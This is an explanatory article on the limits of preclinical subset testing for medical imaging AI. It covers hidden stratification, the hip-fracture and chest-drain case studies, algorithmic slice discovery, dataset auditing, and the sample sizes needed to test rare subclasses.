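# Limits of preclinical subset testing for medical AI

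## What subset testing is and the four gaps it leaves

Subset testing checks a medical artificial intelligence (AI) system before doctors use it on patients. The tester sorts the test cases into clinically important kinds and measures the system's performance on each, instead of reporting one figure for the whole disease. For a fracture detector, the tester would measure how often it finds faint fractures and, separately, how often it finds obvious ones. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Jared Dunnmon proposed that regulators ask for such results. They also conceded that the method does not address four problems: kinds of case that nobody has recognised, kinds that are absent from the test data, the difference between how doctors perform in an experiment and at work, and the habit of deferring to a machine.

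### How developers test a system before use

A developer begins by running the finished system on stored cases that played no part in its training. In the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration, which clears medical devices for sale, recommends that developers measure the device by itself, with no clinician involved. This is the standalone test. It needs a reference standard, meaning an answer that the testers take as true for each case, often the combined reading of several experts. The rest is mostly counting. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show the disease:

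| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls it diseased | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| System calls it disease-free | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system calls diseased, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it calls disease-free, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of the cases it calls diseased that actually have the disease, here only 90 of 180, or 50%.

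Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same system would raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so its positive predictive value would drop to about 8% even though its sensitivity and specificity were unchanged. Developers often test on enriched sets, which contain a larger share of diseased or difficult cases than clinical practice does. The FDA permits this but warns that the resulting estimates may not apply to the device's intended patients.

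Many systems produce a score, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which a case counts as diseased. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the ROC AUC, summarizes the curve as the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random disease-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. But a clinic uses one threshold at a time (the operating point), and two systems with the same AUC can miss different numbers of patients at their operating points.

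A reader study often follows the standalone test. Clinicians interpret a fixed set of past cases, and their decisions do not affect patients. Some reader studies compare the AI with the readers, while others compare the readers' performance with and without its help. For software that marks suspicious areas on images, US rules require evidence that the device improves readers' performance, as the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains. Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), describes the reader study as the most common design before regulatory approval. Developers may also run an external validation, which tests the AI on data from another place.

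Reader studies tend to favor the AI when they average doctors' sensitivity and specificity. A doctor who calls more cases diseased gains sensitivity and loses specificity, so doctors of equal skill sit at different points along one ROC curve. Because the curve bows outward, the average of those points falls inside it. The average therefore makes the doctors look less skilled than they are, while the AI's figures are not lowered in this way. A systematic review that Oakden-Rayner cites found this kind of averaging in at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI.

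Clinical conditions are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory, as the FDA states. Computer-aided mammography is the usual cautionary example. It won approval after early reader studies, but the University of Washington's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* reports that it did not increase cancer detection.

### Why an average can hide a dangerous failure

A label such as "cancer" or "fracture" covers many kinds of case, which differ in how they look and in what they mean for the patient. Each kind is a subclass. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average over the subclasses:

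overall sensitivity = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Here p is the subclass's share of the diseased cases and s is the sensitivity within it. (The same formula holds for ROC AUC if testers compare every subclass with the same disease-free cases.) The weights reflect how common each subclass is, but not how deadly it is.

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon illustrate this with an imaginary cancer detector that matches human doctors in a well-run reader study, both at 95% sensitivity. Most of the cancers are fairly benign, and a short delay in treating them does little harm. One visually distinct subtype, 5% of the total, is aggressive, and any delay drastically shortens the patient's life. Doctors have spent disproportionate effort learning to spot it. The detector learned "cancer" as a single class from data with few examples of the subtype, and its training put no extra weight on the most harmful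 mistakes.

In an extreme version of the example, there are 1,000 cancers, 950 ordinary and 50 aggressive. The system finds all the ordinary ones and misses all the aggressive ones, so its sensitivity is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The doctors find all the aggressive cancers but miss 50 of the ordinary ones, so their sensitivity is about 0.947 on ordinary cancers and 0.95 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.95 overall. A regulator who sees only the overall sensitivities cannot tell the two apart.

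A system with 95% sensitivity misses 5% of diseased cases, so it could miss every case of any subclass that makes up 5% or less of them. Requiring 99% sensitivity lowers that threshold to 1%, but many rare and lethal diseases still fall below it. As Oakden-Rayner notes, a system can also make fewer errors than human experts and still increase the overall risk to patients, because some errors are much worse than others.

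The underlying problem is called hidden stratification, which means that the data contain unlabelled subclasses on which a model performs better or worse than it does overall. Geneticists used the term earlier for unrecognised variation within a population that distorts their analyses.

### The hip-fracture result and what makes a subclass weak

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for the effect in real systems. One was a neural network from 2017 that detects hip fractures on pelvic x-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its ROC AUC was 0.994, about as good as such figures get. A radiologist labelled the fractures by location and appearance, and the team worked out the sensitivity for each label. These are some of the results, with the number of misses that each sensitivity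 implies:

| Subclass | Fractures | Sensitivity | Misses (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fractures | 643 | 0.981 | 12 |
| Cervical (across the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 | 7 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 | 4 |
| Subtrochanteric (lower down the bone) | 29 | 0.957 | 1 |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 1.000 | 0 |

Cervical fractures made up 13% of all fractures but more than half of the misses, and subtle fractures made up 6% but about a third of the misses. The two groups overlap because a fracture can be both cervical and subtle. The detection rate for each group was lower than the overall rate, and both differences were statistically significant.

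The numbers are small. In the version of the paper published in 2020, which Oakden-Rayner reprints in her thesis, the subclasses differed significantly from the overall results in sensitivity at the operating point, but not in AUC. At a much laxer threshold, which gave up half the specificity, the network found essentially all the cervical fractures and 95% of the subtle ones. The weakness on cervical fractures therefore seems to be at least partly due to the choice of threshold, while the subtle fractures lagged even at the laxer one. A developer can move the threshold, but that doesn't help patients whose hospital runs the system at the original setting.

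The team links poor performance on subclasses to four factors: low prevalence, poor labels, subtle visual features and misleading correlates. They tested the first two in controlled experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of everyday photographs, using a network trained on broad categories. Both factors reduced accuracy much more on the subclass than on its broad category. When the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell from 69% to 65%. When they gave a quarter of the mountain pictures wrong labels, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad category fell by five percentage points.

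The evidence on subtle features comes from MURA, a public set of bone and joint x-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an overall AUC of 0.91, but 0.76 on degenerative joint disease and 0.98 on metal implants. Joint disease was more common (43% of the abnormal cases against 11%), but it is faint on an x-ray, and the original labels had marked only 60% of it as abnormal, whereas metal is almost impossible to miss. Rarity alone is thus a poor guide to where a system will fail. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that this weakness would hardly matter in a clinic, since joint disease is seldom urgent.

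A misleading correlate is a feature that often accompanies a disease but is not part of it. A model that relies on such a feature performs badly when that feature is missing. The team's own example was a detector of collapsed lungs that did much worse on patients who did not yet have a chest drain.

These networks are old, but recent papers report the same pattern. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 mammography study, found a higher risk of missed abnormalities in cases with architectural distortion (a pulling of the breast tissue that may show no distinct lump), even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of cancer pathology, describes models with high AUCs that still make substantial errors in subgroups, and recommends that developers report sensitivity and specificity for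 each subgroup.

### The proposal

The obvious remedy would be to label every subclass and test them all. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon give two reasons why nobody does. A well-known dataset of skin lesions lists more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, and a test set with enough cases of each would need more data than the training set. And the list never ends: even those 2,000 categories leave out visual variants that matter, such as lesions with a surgeon's pen marks beside them. So the two authors propose to test fewer subclasses, and to choose them deliberately:

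1. A professional body, such as a college of radiologists, writes a schema for each medical task. The schema lists the classes and the subclasses within them, by appearance as well as by disease.
2. The experts mark the subclasses on which an AI system is likely to do badly, going by factors such as rarity, poor labels and subtle features.
3. They also mark the subclasses in which an error would be dangerous. Those with both marks are the subsets of concern, ideally only a few per task.
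4. Regulators ask every developer for results on the subsets of concern, and treat a system as safe only if it matches human performance there as well as overall.

A collapsed-lung detector would need test results on patients without a chest tube. This task has more subsets of concern than most because nearly any untreated collapsed lung is dangerous.

The argument for subset testing is that it fits within existing regulation and costs little. Experts write the schema once and seldom update it. A developer with enough cases pays only for the extra labels, and one without enough can collect cases of the relevant subclass instead of ten thousand more at random. The serious expense falls on a developer who discovers that the system is unsafe, which, on this argument, is what regulation is for. The research paper by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, however, calls exhaustive labelling time-consuming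 or "practically impossible", since subclasses can differ in demographic and clinical respects as well as in diagnosis. These claims can both be true because subset testing keeps costs low by covering only a short list of subclasses, but it then depends on that list being right.

American rules already cover part of the proposal. The FDA requires test sets for image-analysis software to include enough cases from "important cohorts" for the developer to estimate performance in each. These cohorts include subsets defined by other diseases or by how the image was taken. The rule for software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue has nearly the same wording, as published on the US government's GovInfo site. But under the guidance on standalone tests, subsets need not be large enough for statistical significance unless the developer makes a specific claim about them, and the general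 wording leaves much open about which cohorts count as important. The proposal would add a public list, drawn up by someone other than the seller, of the subclasses that matter for each task.

The second step of the list is weak because experts have to guess where a system will do badly before they have seen its results. If they expect it to do well on a dangerous subclass, that subclass is left off the list and goes untested. The MURA figures illustrate the risk, since anyone going by prevalence would have worried about the metal implants and not about the joint disease. Including every dangerous subclass would be safer, but it would lengthen the list and raise the cost of testing, which was supposed to stay low.

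### What remains out of reach

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon call subset testing a stopgap. They want monitoring after release to cover what it misses, and say that systems whose errors are most dangerous need randomised trials regardless. Four gaps remain even if the experts write a good schema and developers test honestly against it.

Two of the four gaps concern cases. Experts can list only the kinds of case they know about, so the schema omits any subclass that nobody has recognised. The system's errors on that subclass are averaged into the results for some larger class, where they look like ordinary scattered mistakes.

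A subclass that every specialist knows can also be missing from the test data, because it is very rare or does not appear at the hospitals that supplied the data. The schema then has an empty row, and relabelling the existing cases will not fill it.

The other two gaps concern people. The laboratory effect is the difference between how clinicians perform in a reader study and how they perform on similar cases in practice. A system that matches or helps the doctors in a study may therefore not do so in routine care.

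Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system despite other evidence, whether the system flags something or flags nothing. A doctor who would have caught a cancer without the system may overlook it because the system did not mark it.

The weighted average shows how the two pairs of gaps differ. When a subclass is unrecognised or missing, the tester has no separate value of s for it and often doesn't know its share p in the clinic. Better schemas and more data can in principle supply both. With the human gaps, the tester may have a good value of s for every subclass and still have the wrong quantity, because a patient's outcome depends on the sensitivity of the doctor and the system together. A standalone test measures only the system. A reader study with the AI switched on measures the two together, and could do so for each subclass if it had enough cases, but its readers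 know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers.

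## Subclasses that nobody has thought to label

Experts can subdivide any subclass in a schema. The label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, and either kind can grow near the centre of the lung or at its edge, which makes four subclasses. Dividing these by three tumour sizes, two X-ray beam directions and whether the patient has a pacemaker makes 48. A model may well perform about equally on most of them, but nobody knows beforehand which are the exceptions.

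Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a schema can also become obsolete at any time, because new diseases appear and new treatments leave new marks on images. This casts doubt on the hope that experts could write a schema once and seldom update it.

A doctor listing kinds of disease would hardly think of the make of the scanner, the way software processed the image, or a wire in view, but such differences can greatly affect a model's performance. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, examined a network that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It found 59% of them when the beam had passed through the patient from back to front, but only 46% when the beam had passed from front to back, which magnifies the outline of the heart. A radiologist might have thought to check the beam's direction, but the researchers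 also found differences in performance that were not explained by the dataset's more than 80 recorded factors, which covered patients, other illnesses and image characteristics.

### The missing chest drains

The standard example of an unlisted subclass is collapsed lungs without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let out the air trapped around the lung. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a network of a 2017 design, trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. In an error audit, a radiologist looked for common features among the network's false alarms and misses. Unusually many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain.

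The original labels did not mention drains. The radiologist marked each collapsed lung in the test set as drained or undrained, and the team recalculated the results. The ROC AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one and 0.87 overall. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected how well the network recognised patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. Untreated patients are the ones who can die of the condition and who could benefit from a detector.

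The team also reports sensitivities at a lax threshold, where the network raised a false alarm on half of the disease-free images. There it found 99% of the drained lungs and 85% of the undrained ones. At those rates, 100 collapsed lungs in the test set's mixture would produce about 4 misses, and 100 untreated ones would produce 15. A hospital that used the network to find new cases would get the second result after reading a test report based on the first. (The published overall figures are somewhat lower than an 80:20 average of the two subclasses would give, and the paper does not explain why.)

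A careful schema could easily have left out chest drains. Doctors might divide collapsed lungs by size or cause, but a drain is a treatment, not a kind of collapsed lung. Drains are easy to see on an X-ray and correlate with collapsed lungs, so the network could use them as a misleading shortcut.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from this shortcut. Undrained collapsed lungs are often small, and radiologists commonly miss them too, so a network that did not use drains as a cue might still do worse on them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that subtlety may exaggerate the difference. Their comparison cannot separate the two causes, but in either case the network performs worse for untreated patients.

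An error audit has the advantage of starting from the model's actual mistakes rather than the ones experts expected. But it works only if the auditor can see the pattern. The drain was visible, and undrained lungs made up a fifth of the diseased cases. Suppose instead that a system misses 30 cancers, two of them a rare, lethal variant. The auditor might reasonably overlook two slightly odd images among 30. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues are particularly concerned that this method could miss such rare but serious subclasses.

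### The 2021 reply

Two years after that finding appeared, a group that included Oakden-Rayner looked for the same weakness in a commercial product. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a system trained to recognise 124 findings on chest X-rays, including chest drains. The idea was that a network with its own label for drains would be less likely to confuse them with collapsed lungs.

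The test set contained 2,557 X-ray examinations, 57% from a private Australian radiology practice and the rest from a public American collection. Three chest radiologists read each one, with access to the patient's earlier and later images. The team measured performance separately on patients without a drain, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. It decided that a fall in AUC of more than 0.05 would be clinically significant.

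| | Network trained on ChestX-ray14 | Annalise CXR (simple collapsed lungs) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, whole test set | 0.87 | 0.981 |
| AUC, patients without a drain | 0.77 | 0.986 |
| Share of collapsed lungs with a drain | 80% | about 61% |

The "simple" category does not include tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side. On those cases the AUC was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without a drain, though there were only 49 of them. For simple collapsed lungs, the undrained subclass had 65 cases. The adjusted confidence interval for the difference in AUC between this subclass and the whole set ran from −0.002 to 0.011, which rules out a fall of 0.05.

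So this product did not have the drain problem, at least on these data, but the reason is less certain. Seah and colleagues credit the finer labels. They point out that the largest drop, to 0.968, came in patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups that the training labels did not cover. They also note that a collapsed lung is harder to see when the patient is lying down, which would produce the same drop. The study did not compare the product with an otherwise identical network trained on coarser labels, so it did not measure how much the finer labels helped. Better training data or a better network overall could account for much of the improvement.

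The test images also came from the same population as the training images, and the paper reports AUCs but no sensitivities at the threshold a hospital would use. Nine of the eleven authors worked for the vendor or were on secondment to it, and the vendor paid for the study. Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two. None of this makes the figures wrong, but the product still needed independent testing on external data, as the authors say.

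Another possible fix, besides finer labels, is to train the network on outlines of the finding. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a prototype that learned from both yes-or-no labels and outlines of the collapsed lung's edge. An outline marks the part of the image that justifies the label, which excludes a drain elsewhere in the chest.

Both repairs require someone to identify the problem first. Seah and colleagues could test undrained lungs because an auditor had noticed them two years earlier. Their good result on four named subgroups gives a buyer reason to trust the product on those four, but little evidence of how it performs on subgroups that nobody has named.

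### Searching for weak groups by algorithm

An audit relies on a person to notice the pattern, while slice discovery uses an algorithm for the first part of that job. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target as a group of cases that is as coherent as possible and on which the model's average error exceeds its error on the whole population by more than a chosen margin. Without the coherence requirement, the worst group would be the set of all mistakes, which has an accuracy of zero but is uninformative.

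In its simplest form the search goes like this:

1. The tester runs the finished model on labelled test cases and saves its internal features for each case. These are the numbers that the network computes from the image just before it produces a score.
2. A clustering algorithm groups cases with similar features. The common k-means method places a chosen number of centres among the cases, assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the groups settle.
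3. The tester compares the error rates of the clusters.
4. An expert looks at images from the worst and best clusters and tries to name what distinguishes them.
5. If the expert finds a plausible name, the tester labels that feature throughout the test set and measures the new subclass like any other.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested k-means on tasks where they already knew the subclasses. They divided the diseased cases into two to five clusters, considered only clusters with more than 100 cases, and selected a pair with very different error rates. The method worked well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. An expert comparing the two sets of images would have had a good chance of noticing the difference, even without suspecting beforehand that drains mattered.

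Clustering failed on MURA, a set of limb X-rays, even though the network did far better on metal implants than on degenerative joint disease. Joint disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, and metal implants made up 29% and 26%, respectively. These differences are too small for anyone to have recovered either subclass from the clusters.

Another drawback is that the minimum cluster size can hide small subclasses. The hip-fracture test set contained only 38 subtle fractures, too few to form their own cluster under this rule. Lowering the minimum would allow smaller clusters, but more of them would have low accuracy only by chance. If a model is 90% accurate on every kind of case and a tester divides the test set at random into 15 groups of 50, the worst group will typically have an accuracy of about 83%. A tester who picks the worst cluster therefore needs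 to measure its accuracy again on cases that weren't used to choose it, or at least compare it with random groups of the same size.

### Later methods

Two methods from 2022, Domino and Spotlight, also search learned features for coherent groups with many errors. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted Domino for medical images. Their version takes its description of each image from a separate, general-purpose network called CLIP, because the model under test may have discarded details that would help to explain its failures. It then combines that description with the model's own prediction and fits a statistical mixture of groups, using this quantity:

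sum over all cases i of log [ sum over all groups j of P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ ]

Here zᵢ is the description of image i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it, and P(j) is the share of cases in group j. The first conditional probability is higher when the images in a group resemble each other, and the second is higher when they receive similar predictions. The tester sets γ to balance the two. As γ rises, performance differs more between groups, but past some point the images in each group have little in common beyond similar predictions.

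To test whether the method recovers a hidden subclass, the researchers added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, and made both more common on images with an enlarged heart. In the strongest version, 80% of the diseased images and 20% of the others carried the tag. A network trained on these images could use the tag as a shortcut. The researchers treated the lines as a recorded factor and the tag as unrecorded. Splitting the test images by the lines missed most of the damage to the network's performance, while the groups that the method found captured the much larger differences caused by the tag. This held at all three strengths of correlation they tried.

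That is encouraging, but a tag in the corner of an X-ray is about as conspicuous as a hidden feature can be, and a faint fracture is harder to find.

In unaltered data the true subclasses are unknown, so Bissoto and colleagues could only show that model performance differed more across the discovered groups than across the recorded ones. In a set of skin lesions, the model was right 5% of the time on one discovered group of 738, of which 17 were malignant. In their 2026 study of enlarged hearts, sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across 15 discovered groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across 17 groups defined by recorded factors such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam.

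Some of the extra disparity in those ranges comes from how the method forms its groups. In the worst of the 15 groups by accuracy, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity 0.02, meaning the network classified practically every image as diseased. The method had grouped these images partly because the network gave them the same classification. Any group of cases that a model classifies as diseased will have high sensitivity and low specificity, whatever the images show, so the group's accuracy of 0.61 is close to an ordinary positive predictive value. Its AUC was also low, at 0.67, but restricting a group to high scores tends to lower the AUC too.

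Other groups look more like real discoveries. Two of them consisted largely of patients with support devices such as tubes and lines, yet the network found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The patients in these two groups differ in some way that the recorded factors do not capture.

This is the weak point of step 4. Bissoto and colleagues tried to describe each group by finding recorded factors that were unusually common in it, but seven of their 15 descriptions include the word "unknown". Pacemakers were a defining feature of one badly performing group, but the researchers could see this only because a separate project had annotated pacemakers in 200 of the test images. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly criticizes the field for discovering groups that "may still be clinically opaque", and proposes tying them to features that people can interpret.

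A wrong name does limited harm if the tester carries out step 5, because relabelling will show that the model performs no worse on the named subclass than on the rest. A group with no name is harder to deal with, because experts cannot add it to a schema and a hospital cannot warn its doctors about it. The hospital can still give the images to specialists to review.

### Differences that nobody can see

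Researchers usually hope that an expert will recognise the group once the algorithm has found it, but some groups may have no visible feature to recognise. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, also argue that a model's internal features are a poor place to look for such groups, because training encourages a network to discard irrelevant variation in its input. If it fails on images with an unusual kind of noise, its features may retain no trace of that noise.

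The researchers instead cluster the images by frequency content. A Fourier transform splits an image into coarse patterns, such as the broad shape of the lungs, and fine ones, such as edges and grain. They average the signal strength at each level of fineness to get a profile for each image, then group images whose profiles have the same shape. This step needs neither disease labels nor the model's predictions.

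In one study, researchers trained networks on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on three other collections. Clusters of images differed in AUC more than random groups with the same sizes and the same mixture of diseased and healthy images, in some cases nearly twice as much. For fluid around the lungs in one collection, the worst cluster had an AUC of 0.645, while groups defined by age, sex or view all had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863.

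The 0.645 is less impressive than it looks because it matches the result for the study's outlier group, which the researchers formed by merging all clusters with fewer than ten images. These images need not resemble one another, so the group does not meet the usual requirement of coherence. In another collection, the outliers did slightly better than average on two of the three conditions. The researchers work at AZmed, a vendor of medical AI, and the manuscript was still under review. The result is best read as evidence that unusual images are often risky, and a hospital could use software to flag them before a model reads them.

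### Auditing the dataset

The methods described so far need a trained model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a test from a group at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA that looks for problems in the data before anyone trains a model. For every attribute recorded with the cases, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, it estimates how likely a model would be to use that attribute as a shortcut.

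A shortcut has to satisfy two conditions. The attribute must carry information about the diagnosis, and the model must be able to detect it in the image. G-AUDIT measures the first, called utility, as

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis and H(Y | A) is what remains of it after learning the attribute. An attribute unrelated to the diagnosis has a utility of zero. For the second, called detectability, the researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute from the image, and measure how much information its predictions carry about the true value. When the disease itself changes the image, they do this separately within each diagnosis. Otherwise the network could guess the attribute just by recognising the disease.

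They applied the test to a public set of 25,331 skin-lesion images. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top-ranked attributes are unrelated to skin. They are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic, and clinics differ in what share of their lesions are malignant. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but a network could still predict the original height, which a dermatologist would not think to list as a subclass.

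To put these figures in clinical terms, the team added an artificial mark to the images, as informative as the real attributes but always visible, and trained a network on them. When the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis in every test image, the AUC dropped by about 0.2. This was a deliberately bad case, and the pattern is unlikely to reverse completely in a real clinic. The test also worked on intensive care records, where many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements. A model can learn from these gaps because whether a nurse recorded a temperature can be a clue about the patient.

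Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would have caught the chest drains automatically, but it would have needed a record of which patients had drains, and the ChestX-ray14 labels did not include one. The test ranks known attributes, including many that doctors would overlook, but cannot identify new ones. It also detects only shortcuts, so it cannot flag a subtle fracture that is difficult because there is little to see. Even when an attribute scores high on both measures, an expert has to judge whether it is a flaw in the data or a legitimate medical clue.

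### Why no search is complete

Every clustering method groups cases by some set of features, so two cases with the same features must end up in the same group, even if a doctor would tell them apart. If a subclass the model handles poorly overlaps with other cases in those features, every cluster that contains part of the subclass will also contain some of those other cases, and their results will dilute its error rate. This may have happened with the joint disease in MURA. The signs were faint and the labels poor, so the network may not have learned features that set those cases apart.

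Using another network's features, or the frequency profile, changes which subclasses overlap. This may reveal a subclass that can't be distinguished in the model's own features, but it will miss others. Some clinically important differences do not appear in the image, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, so no analysis of images can find them.

A tester also cannot try every possible group. A test set with 300 diseased cases has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, roughly 10⁹⁰, and any model that makes mistakes will perform terribly on some of them. The tester has to restrict the search to groups that are coherent by some measure, larger than some minimum size and worse than average by some margin. If the search finds nothing, the method has detected no such group in these data. That is useful to know, but it does not prove that the model has no weak subclasses.

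Such a search would be more useful if testers knew how often the methods find a weak subclass that exists. Testers could measure this by taking many datasets with known weak subclasses, hiding the labels, running the search and counting the successes. Only two of the medical results above come close to such a test. K-means separated the known subclass in the collapsed-lung data but not in the limb X-rays, and the adapted version of Domino recovered a planted hospital tag. Neither gives a success rate that a regulator could apply to subtle fractures or aggressive cancers. The studies on unaltered data show that the methods find groups with larger differences than the recorded factors do, but these studies cannot count the groups the methods missed.

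For now, slice discovery is most useful for deciding which images an expert should look at first. It takes little extra work once a labelled test set exists, and a single discovery like the chest drains can change how testers evaluate a whole class of products. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cautioned that more advanced methods might not help much either, which would leave testers dependent on slow, methodical human review.

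## Subclasses that are too rare for the test data or absent from it

After experts name a subclass, testers still need cases of it. If the subclass is rare, a larger sample can supply enough cases, though it takes more work to collect. A larger sample doesn't help if the source has no such cases.

### Missing by chance

Suppose a subclass makes up a share p of the diseased cases, and a developer picks n diseased cases at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the subclass is

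(1 − p)ⁿ

The hip-fracture test set contained 643 fractures. A type that accounts for 1 in 1,000 fractures would be absent from a set of that size with probability 0.999⁶⁴³, or about 53%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer would need about 3,000 fractures. Even then, a set with only one such case would give a sensitivity of either 0% or 100%, and neither would be a reliable estimate.

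### How little a few cases can show

The hip-fracture network found about 34 of the 38 subtle fractures, or 89%. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method for proportions, runs from 76% to 96%. From this result, a hospital can't tell whether the network misses 4 in every 100 subtle fractures or 24.

The usual formula for the number of cases a tester needs is

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

where s is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable error on either side. To measure a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points, n is 139. Halving the error to 2.5 points quadruples it, to about 550.

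Even 139 cases of a rare subclass can be very hard to find. In breast screening, Oakden-Rayner puts the prevalence of detected cancer at 0.3–0.7%. If the prevalence is 0.5% and the subclass makes up 5% of cancers, a developer who samples at random needs 139 / 0.05 = 2,780 cancers, and therefore 2,780 / 0.005 = 556,000 screens. (The figure would be about 930,000 at a prevalence of 0.3%, or 400,000 at 0.7%.) A programme that screens 50,000 women a year would take about 11 years to collect that many, and would probably replace some of its machines in that time.

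A perfect score on a small subclass is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a system misses a share f of the subclass, the chance that it misses none of n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives f ≈ 3/n, the rule of three. A system that found all of 38 cases could still miss about 8% of such cases. The hip-fracture network found all 192 moderately displaced fractures, so its miss rate on those is probably below 1.6%. A developer needs about 300 cases with no misses to claim at least 99% sensitivity.

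| Cases of the subclass | 95% interval if the system finds 90% | Upper limit on the miss rate if it finds all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 26% |
| 40 | 77% to 96% | 7% |
| 140 | 84% to 94% | 2% |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% |

Published intervals can be narrow even when a subclass has too few cases to test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital encounters. Only one of the 1,397 women admitted through obstetrics had sepsis. The ROC AUC for this group was 0.04 (interval 0.03 to 0.05) under one definition of sepsis and 0.80 (interval 0.78 to 0.81) under another.

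With a single diseased case, the AUC is the share of the other patients who scored lower than that one woman. The researchers estimated the interval by resampling their data, but resampling cannot produce a second septic patient. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on the roughly 1,400 women without sepsis. It does not show how the software would score the next obstetric patient who develops sepsis. A reader should check the number of diseased cases in a subclass before looking at the interval.

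### Testing many subclasses at once

Testing more subclasses raises the chance of false alarms. Suppose a system performs equally well on 48 subclasses of lung cancer, and the tester flags any subclass whose result differs from the rest at the usual 5% significance level. On average, the tester will flag 2.4 subclasses by chance. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%.

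The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real weaknesses harder to detect. With 48 tests, the tester needs about 390 cases per subclass instead of 139 to get an interval of the same width. This trade-off is questionable for a safety test, because an undetected weakness can kill a patient, whereas a false alarm only gives the developer some extra work.

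The tester can instead measure each flagged subclass again on new cases, as with clusters that an algorithm has picked out, but the tester doesn't have new cases of a rare subclass. The short list of subsets of concern that Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose also helps, provided that experts write it before anyone sees the results. With five subclasses, the chance of a false alarm is only 23%.

### Why more of the same data may not help

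The calculations so far assume that the tester draws cases at random from the patients the system will serve, which is often not true. If a source contains no cases of a subclass, p is zero for that source, and any sample from it will lack the subclass, however large n is.

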